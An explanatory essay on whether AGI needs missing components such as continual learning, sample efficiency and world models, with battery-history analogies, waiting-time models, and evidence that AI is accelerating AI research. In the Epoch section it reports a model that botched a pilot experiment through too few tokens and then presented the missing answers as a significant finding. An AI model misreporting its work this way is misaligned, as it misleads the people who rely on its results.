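Reynolds regards long context windows and external storage as ways to fake lasting memory. The difference between fake and real memory may not matter for a project that takes a week. A fair test for longer work would have one copy of a model work in an office for three months, then compare it with a fresh copy that had the same notes. If the experienced copy did no better, everything it had learned would be in the notes.

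### Learning from few examples

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to become competent. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, somewhere between 50,000 and a million or more times as many. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own laboratory, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research.

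Larger models do learn more from each token, so perhaps size alone could close the gap. Patel argues that it cannot, and his reason is the nearest thing in this debate to a proof. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, fitted an equation to the prediction error L of many language models:

L = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model can remove. A and B are constants, and the fitted exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. When a developer divides a fixed computing budget between N and D in the best way, the parameter term is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the parameter term. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error, so the model could manage with less data by a factor of

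1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. He estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more efficient, so making the same kind of model larger would leave nearly all of the gap. The equation describes one family of methods trained on one kind of data. A new method could follow a different curve, and Patel concludes that people already do.

He also argues that evolution could have given us good learning rules but hardly the equivalent of a pretrained model. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model takes up terabytes. Humans also learn from far fewer tokens than a model does, even if we count everything they see and hear, which raises their total to tens or hundreds of billions. People who are born blind or deaf receive much less sensory data and are just as intelligent.

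Evidence from 2026 points the other way for a different kind of learning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%. In it, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. MindStudio, a software company, notes that the test set-up preserved the model's reasoning between moves, whereas older models in OpenAI's comparison were tested without this feature. It adds that the ARC Prize team does not consider a perfect score to be proof of general intelligence.

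Astra therefore learned new rules from a few moves, but only after training on an enormous amount of data. Patel's calculation is about that training, while the games measure what the trained model can do with something new. If models become good enough at learning after training, inefficient training will mainly make them more expensive to develop.

Patel himself doubts that inefficient learning matters for much office work. A developer pays for training once and can spread the expense over billions of sessions, whereas each human has to learn separately. Graphite likewise became the standard anode even though it holds only a tenth as much charge per gram as lithium metal. Patel expects inefficient learning to matter more in jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

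### Models of the physical world

A world model is an internal model of how surroundings change and how they respond to actions. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models lack a good one and cannot get it by predicting text. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a system that would learn largely from video and predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of every detail of the picture.

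The best evidence for his view comes from robotics. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate a robot arm or a humanoid robot by remote control within hours. The machine is evidently capable of the work, so the missing part must be in the software. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but their systems still cannot do complex, open-ended tasks. Driving looks similar, since a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice and self-driving cars have needed far more.

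Even so, language models are improving at physical tasks. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model, released in November 2026, a score of 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a test of simulated robotics, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic ran the test itself, and a simulation leaves out much of what makes real objects difficult to handle. But the score should not have more than doubled between versions if predicting text gave a model no usable grasp of space and motion.

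Fable 5 also finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. Earlier Claude models had needed extra software to help them play. A game drawn on a grid is much simpler than a kitchen, but in this case the software that had seemed to supply a missing component was needed only temporarily.

The definition of AGI matters more for this candidate than for the others. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch, so an AI could score 100 without being able to fold a shirt. It would still need to interpret video and reason about space, and GPT-5 earned only four of the ten points for vision.

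### Reliability and safety

Reliability means getting things right consistently, including in unusual cases. It matters most in long tasks because errors accumulate. If a task has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task without a mistake only 37% of the time. Reaching 90% would require an error rate of about one step in a thousand. The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the mistakes, so a system that notices its own errors can do far better than this.

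Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, has long argued that neural networks will not become reliable by themselves. He wants to combine them with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. The paper's ability profile gives him some support, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored four out of ten for retrieving memories, which includes avoiding invented facts.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the remaining weaknesses of newer models are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model produced a site covering 35 major works, and Mollick and other AI systems found no major factual errors in it. But the first version was joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model had not identified any of these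 problems itself, but it fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out. He calls the model "almost" AGI by his own definition, which covers only intellectual work on a computer.

Safety is a separate requirement, because a reliable system could still do harm. Anthropic diverts many questions about biology and cybersecurity from Fable 5.2 to less capable models, since people could misuse the stronger model to make weapons or attack computers. Exxon also gave up some performance for safety when it replaced pure lithium with a safer alloy that stored less energy. Such measures make a particular product less dangerous but don't remove the cause of the danger.

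An unsafe AGI would still be AGI, just as Moli Energy's lithium metal cell was still a battery after it was recalled. Safety is therefore a component needed for an AGI that people can use, but the lack of it may not delay the development of AGI. The first three candidates would affect both development and use.

### The reply from scale

The best-known case against searching for missing components is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but in each field, general methods that could use more computing power, such as search and learning, eventually did much better. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building in their ideas of how minds work and instead build systems that can discover such things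 themselves.

On this view, a list of missing components is a list of what current systems do badly, and such lists tend to go out of date. GPT-4 scored zero points for reasoning about new problems, and GPT-5 scored seven. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that more training might be enough without solving continual learning, because models could bring broad knowledge to a job and learn the rest from a long context. His company sells such models, but the Slay the Spire result is the kind of evidence that would support his position. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines how a shortage of data could stop rapid progress and concludes that it would probably only slow it.

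Sutton supports their position only in part. His essay favors general methods and computing power, but today's language models are only one way of using them. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he argued that language models imitate what people write and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions, so he expects another method to overtake them.

Another weakness of the reply is that "present methods" keep changing. GPT-4 learned mostly by predicting text, but much of the later progress in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Someone who believes in components can call that a discovery, while someone who believes in scale can call it an old method with more computing power. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) suggests why both descriptions fit. Reinforcement learning needed new algorithms, but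 it could only start working once pretrained models were good enough to succeed occasionally, since a model that never succeeds never receives a reward. The Oxford cathode similarly had to wait for a carbon anode.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, guessed in December 2025 that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs. He still wanted to push scaling as far as it would go, and thought it might conceivably be enough.

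### A few inventions or many small gains?

The history of AI software gives some idea of how much single inventions have mattered. Researchers measure an improvement by how much it reduces the computing power needed to reach the same performance. Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient by this measure between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to find out which changes were responsible.

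Researchers trained small models and removed one improvement at a time, such as a better way to normalise numbers inside the network or to encode the position of a word. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplied together, the individual gains come to 21.7-fold, but all the improvements combined gave only 7.9-fold because they overlap.

Then they compared two whole designs at different sizes. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is an older network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can relate all the tokens in a passage to each other at once. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one, and extrapolating to the computing power of a typical notable model of 2023 gives 352-fold. Part of the remaining gain came from the Hoffmann equation, which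 gave a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more data.

Because these gains multiply, it is easiest to compare them as doublings:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 × | 8.5 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 × | 1.9 |
| All other changes measured or estimated | 2.6 × | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360 × | 11.7 |

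Two changes thus account for 88% of the doublings. The transformer figure is a long extrapolation from experimental models with at most 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap with the transformer. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 they set out to explain, and they did not test improvements in data.

Patel and Han did test them, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined published model recipes with public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 text came from the whole web, with a trained classifier used to choose pages that improve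 a model.

The two studies seem to disagree mostly because they cover different changes. Patel and Han's comparison starts with the 2019 recipe, GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the biggest invention. Together, the results suggest one very large step followed by many small ones, a good share of them in data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly concludes that a handful of changes that help at scale, along with better data, may explain most of what people call algorithmic progress.

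Patel and Han warn against dismissing the model work. Much of it made larger training runs possible by preventing numerical breakdowns or saving memory, a benefit they could not measure in their small runs. Sony's engineers did similar work when they made coarser cathode grains and found a better binder. These changes added little to the cell's theoretical energy, but Sony would not have had a product without them.

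None of this fits the premise that each missing ability needs its own discovery. The transformer made a network better at learning almost anything, rather than adding reasoning, vision or memory specifically. Several abilities followed as developers supplied more data and computing power. A future breakthrough could likewise fill several gaps at once.

### Freelance projects and office work

Testing AI on real work is one way to judge how much its missing abilities matter in practice. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test built from real freelance jobs. According to Tech Brew (2025), it contains 240 complete projects. They include 3D design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's version is at least as good.

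The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025, equivalent to six projects. Mazeika told Tech Brew that agents could not yet automate people's jobs but that things could look very different in five years. By the following summer, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

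Some of the rise came from better tools. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that each system behind the summer results had a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. The 2025 and 2026 scores therefore do not measure models alone. This hardly matters for the scaling argument, because its defenders expect tools and training to fill gaps. But the sixteenfold rise in about a year is a problem for the component argument, since it happened without a known solution to continual learning or sample efficiency.

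AI models had much less success with the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The best models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have sent every piece of work back for revision.

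Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still drew a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer drew a simple one. Models did better when the task was clearly defined than when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgement.

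*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models tended to stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

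The result "none on any task" is less conclusive than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, it will always show AI failing at the rest. The pass mark also hides progress, since the best average rose from 65% to 82% in less than a month while the number of passes stayed at zero.

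The two tests also require different amounts of background knowledge. A freelance client writes a brief that a stranger can follow without any history with the company. Epoch's staff use knowledge they have picked up on the job, including what a good Epoch chart looks like and which results to doubt. This pattern could come from a lack of continual learning, or from a general weakness in judgement that shrinks with each new model. Scores on both kinds of work are rising so far. If scores on the open-ended tasks level off while scores on well-defined ones keep rising, the case for a missing component will become much stronger.

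### Was the transformer AI's cobalt oxide?

AI has already needed one chain of components. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that works out how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. There was too little data and computing power at the time to show what the method could do. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, supplied the data in 2009. Graphics chips, developed for video games, supplied the computing power because they were good at the arithmetic that neural networks need. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton combined all three and won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. The transformer followed in 2017.

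The history of neural networks closely resembles the battery's in some respects. The wait from 1986 to 2012 was 26 years. Important components came from industries with other aims, just as Sony's coating machines came from magnetic tape production. Neural networks also had a small early market in the 1990s, reading handwritten cheques for banks, comparable to Exxon's watch cells. And a component that looked like a failure only needed to be combined with the right others, as graphite did.

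But AI's parts were less essential than the battery's. No quantity of titanium disulfide will give the 4 V that the cobalt oxide cathode made possible. An LSTM, by contrast, could in principle have matched a typical notable transformer of 2023 with 352 times the computing power, by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. They cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the computing power behind notable models, a rate that gives a factor of 352 in about four years. The real penalty would have been larger, because an LSTM has to read its text in order and cannot spread the work over many chips as easily. Even so, the transformer's benefit was to get more from the same computing power.

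The same distinction applies to today's candidates for missing components. Sample efficiency looks most like a ceiling, since even an infinitely large model would close only a small part of the gap, but it is also the one developers can most easily work around by spending more money. Reliability has tended to improve with each generation of models. Continual learning is the hardest to classify, because notes and long contexts keep getting better and nobody knows how much of the knowledge a skilled job requires will fit into them.

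A missing component may also be hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention whose benefits grow with scale can show little improvement in a small experiment, or even perform worse than the method it replaces. A method that solves continual learning could already be published, but tested only on models too small to show its value.

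## Would missing AGI components take decades to find?

Suppose AGI does lack a few components. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* lists continual learning and world models among those Hassabis considers necessary. The wait for AGI would depend on how many components are missing, whether researchers have to find them in a particular order, how long each search takes, and whether a substitute can replace a component they never find.

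### A waiting-time illustration

In this example, which uses invented numbers, AGI still needs three discoveries, and each takes six years on average. If they are made one after another, they take about 18 years on average, roughly as long as the battery did. The waits are independent and exponentially distributed, so a search's chance of succeeding next month doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. A team that has searched for ten years without success still has six more to go on average.

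If each search can start only after the previous one has succeeded, the average wait is

6 + 6 + 6 = 18 years

If all three start together, any of them can succeed first, so the first success takes a third of six years on average. The next takes half of six years, because two searches are still running, and the last takes the full six:

2 + 3 + 6 = 11 years

Changing the assumptions gives these averages, in years:

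| Assumption | One after another | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Three discoveries, six years each | 18 | 11 |
| Ten discoveries, six years each | 60 | 17.6 |
| Three discoveries, with two equally good solutions to each | 9 | 5.5 |
| Three discoveries, every search ten times faster | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Three discoveries, only two searches ten times faster | 7.2 | 6.1 |

The number of missing components matters much less when researchers can look for them all at once. Faster research shortens the wait a great deal, but only if every search speeds up. If one of the three searches stays slow, the average wait is still more than six years, even though the other two take only about seven months each.

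Search times also vary widely around the averages. Three searches in a row have a 5% chance of finishing within five years and a 35% chance of taking more than twenty. A single history, such as the battery's, is therefore weak evidence of how long a similar chain would usually take.

Long lists of requirements can also distort a forecast by counting the same failures more than once. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* gives one step a probability of 60% and multiplies it by ten other factors. Eleven steps at 60% each would leave a probability of 0.4%. A commenter objected that the 60% already seemed to allow for the ways complicated projects go wrong in practice, and that later factors counted some of those failures again. The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding.

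### Why the battery fits neither case

The searches for the battery's electrodes overlapped. Besenhard was putting lithium into graphite in Munich before Goodenough's group had begun work on its cathode. But a carbon anode was much less useful without a high-voltage cathode, so finding one electrode changed how much people wanted the other. Manufacturing, however, had to come later, because Sony could not design a production line before the electrodes were chosen.

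The battery's parts also had to work together, and chemists rejected graphite for years because they tested it in the wrong solvent. Similarly, a continual learning method that fails in one kind of AI model might work in another. The illustration leaves out this kind of delay because it assumes that everyone recognises a discovery when it arrives.

An exponentially distributed wait can also end on the first day, whereas developing a battery takes some minimum time. Brodd's fastest schedule for a new battery is ten years.

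### Faster experiments, more money and better communication

Comparing battery research with AI research is only an analogy, but it gives some idea of how fast a search might go. A battery chemist first had to make a material, which for the Oxford cathode meant three firings in a furnace. Proving that a cell would last took far longer. If one charge and one discharge together take eight hours, then 500 cycles take

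500 × 8 = 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months

A laboratory can cycle a hundred cells at the same time, but it still waits five and a half months for the result. Many AI experiments, such as short training runs on small models, take hours or days, and a researcher can then change the code and start again immediately.

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, observes that new drivers of AI progress have appeared every couple of years. If each one counted as a missing component, three in a row would take about six years instead of 18. But this estimate includes only discoveries researchers have already made, and leaves out longstanding problems they haven't solved, such as continual learning.

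Research findings also spread faster now. Yoshino read the Oxford group's paper more than two years after it came out, whereas AI researchers post papers online and others can try the published code the same day. But the leading companies keep much of their best work secret. When the non-profit METR, which measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Whittingham's battery likewise stayed inside Exxon for about four years before he published it. If one AI company found a memory method and another found a better way to learn from few examples, they might not know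 that together they had what they needed.

AI also has many more people searching. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), worldwide corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025. American organisations released 50 notable models that year, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones five. In the illustration, ten teams looking independently for the same component would find it in about seven months on average, instead of six years for one team. They would gain far less if all ten tried the same approach. South Africa's long battery programme put most of its effort into molten sodium, which did not speed up the development of the lithium-ion battery.

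Customers already pay for AI systems that lack the components AGI supposedly needs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. By contrast, the world market for lithium-ion cells was only a little over $3 billion in 2003, twelve years after Sony's launch, and Exxon's watch cells brought in far too little to pay for the search for a better anode.

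Some of the revenue might not help the search. Eisler argued that battery researchers preferred gains they could demonstrate quickly, and a company with paying customers has a similar reason to improve its existing product. Even so, a search that pays for itself is less likely to end as abruptly as Exxon's did.

### What could still make the search slow

Some AI experiments, like battery cycling tests, are slow because the change being measured takes a long time. To find out whether a model gets better at an office job over three months, a developer has to let it work for three months. If each version depends on the results of the last, ten versions take two and a half years. Simulated offices could shorten this, but only if they contain the tacit knowledge that makes real jobs hard to learn. Robots learning to work in people's homes are slow to test for the same reason, and breakages add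 to the difficulty.

Large training runs are a different obstacle, because some inventions show their value only at scale. A company that can afford three of its largest runs a year can test only a few such inventions, and it will hesitate to use a run on an idea that looked useless in a small model.

The hardest problem may be that nobody has a specification for AGI. Goodenough could predict that an oxide would give a higher voltage than a sulfide, and chemists could use Faraday's law to calculate how much charge an anode could hold before they made it. AI researchers have benchmarks, but a model can do well on them and still fail at ordinary work. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* suggests memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight as missing functions, but adds, "I dunno what’s missing, but something is."

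An unknown requirement doesn't have to cause a long delay, since researchers can sometimes meet it by trial and error, as chemists did when they found a solvent that worked with graphite. Fast, cheap experiments help most with such discoveries, provided researchers can tell when one has worked.

### Is AI speeding up its own research?

AI systems now do part of the searching. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

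IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did. The AI counted as leading a task if it did most of it from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

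A model from the same family did the rating, which is a reason for caution. The estimate also measures who does the work rather than how fast it goes. If the 26% had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have gone only 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people still have to check what it produces.

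METR tried to measure speed directly in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the newer model helped more. But the pilot covered a single task with an obvious measure of success, and finding a new component is a much vaguer task.

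*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's company-wide study of Anthropic, in which a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

The doubling is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could be read as showing one jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

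In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He was describing his own company's work, so his statement is weaker evidence than METR's outside study.

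In January 2026, before any of these results, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concluded that the existing evidence was not enough to forecast how automated AI research would develop. METR has since had far better access, but readers cannot check the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

If all three searches in the illustration went twice as fast, the averages would fall from 18 years to 9 and from 11 years to 5.5. That assumes AI helps as much with finding an unknown component as with raising scores on well-defined tasks, which nobody has shown.

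### How far computing power limits the speed-up

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so making them ten times faster does not make discovery ten times faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

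Labour here includes the work of AI systems, and research compute is the computing power available for experiments. With ten times the labour and the same compute, progress is about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). A company would need about 66 times the labour to make progress ten times as fast through labour alone. Ten times as much of both would also achieve this, but chips are much harder to multiply than copies of a program.

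AI improves both because software gets better and because companies train their models with more computing power each year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, therefore estimates that software progress must be two to three times faster to double overall progress. She gives labour and experiments equal weight, so labour must become four to nine times faster. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner when they work faster, so she estimates that labour would by now need to be perhaps ten times faster. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

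Other estimates differ widely. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggested about five times, and estimated that another forecasting group's model implied around eight. Anthropic's statements implied about 40. If Anthropic was right, even very capable research assistants would have shortened the wait only modestly.

Cotra mentions that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her own estimate, but this is weak support. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing, and cited research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

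Tadepalli disputes how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. He argues that when a company's researchers become faster, the company has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that computing power causes part of the acceleration. He puts AI's share below half, while METR puts it at 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but that finding doesn't rule out Tadepalli's explanation, which concerns compute for research.

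Both sides expect AI to speed up research, and the practical question is whether the speedup compounds. If research now moves at twice its old pace and that pace doubles every year, work that would have taken 18 years at the old pace would take just under three. Cotra thinks compounding is a reasonable default, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A shortage of chips or good ideas could still interrupt the compounding, and a three-month workplace test would still take three months even if an AI designed it.

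A component that researchers can describe and test on a computer therefore seems unlikely to take decades to find. Decades are more plausible for a component that nobody has identified, or one that requires years of physical trials. People could also choose to wait longer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for AI developers to coordinate on slowing down, and the company says its figures on automated research would change if they did.

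### When forecasters expect AGI

Expert forecasts allow for much more than missing components, since they also cover cost, reliability and commercial release. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, surveyed a panel between 20 April and 11 May. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that

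- outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job
- costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour

The question was when more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

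The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including it moves the even-odds date to around 2057, if we interpolate linearly between the panel's medians. On these forecasts, AGI would most likely take decades. But the definition is demanding, because a system that surpassed professionals in every office job but one would not count. Waiting for a majority of the panel to agree could also add delay.

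The survey also closed before METR's study of Anthropic. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This suggests that the forecast left little room for unexpected progress in programming, but it does not prove that 2050 is too late, because programming is one of the easiest kinds of work to test and improve.

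Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. It bases part of its forecast on when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That milestone is a useful sign of how fast searches for missing components might go, but a company could reach it without knowing which component to look for.
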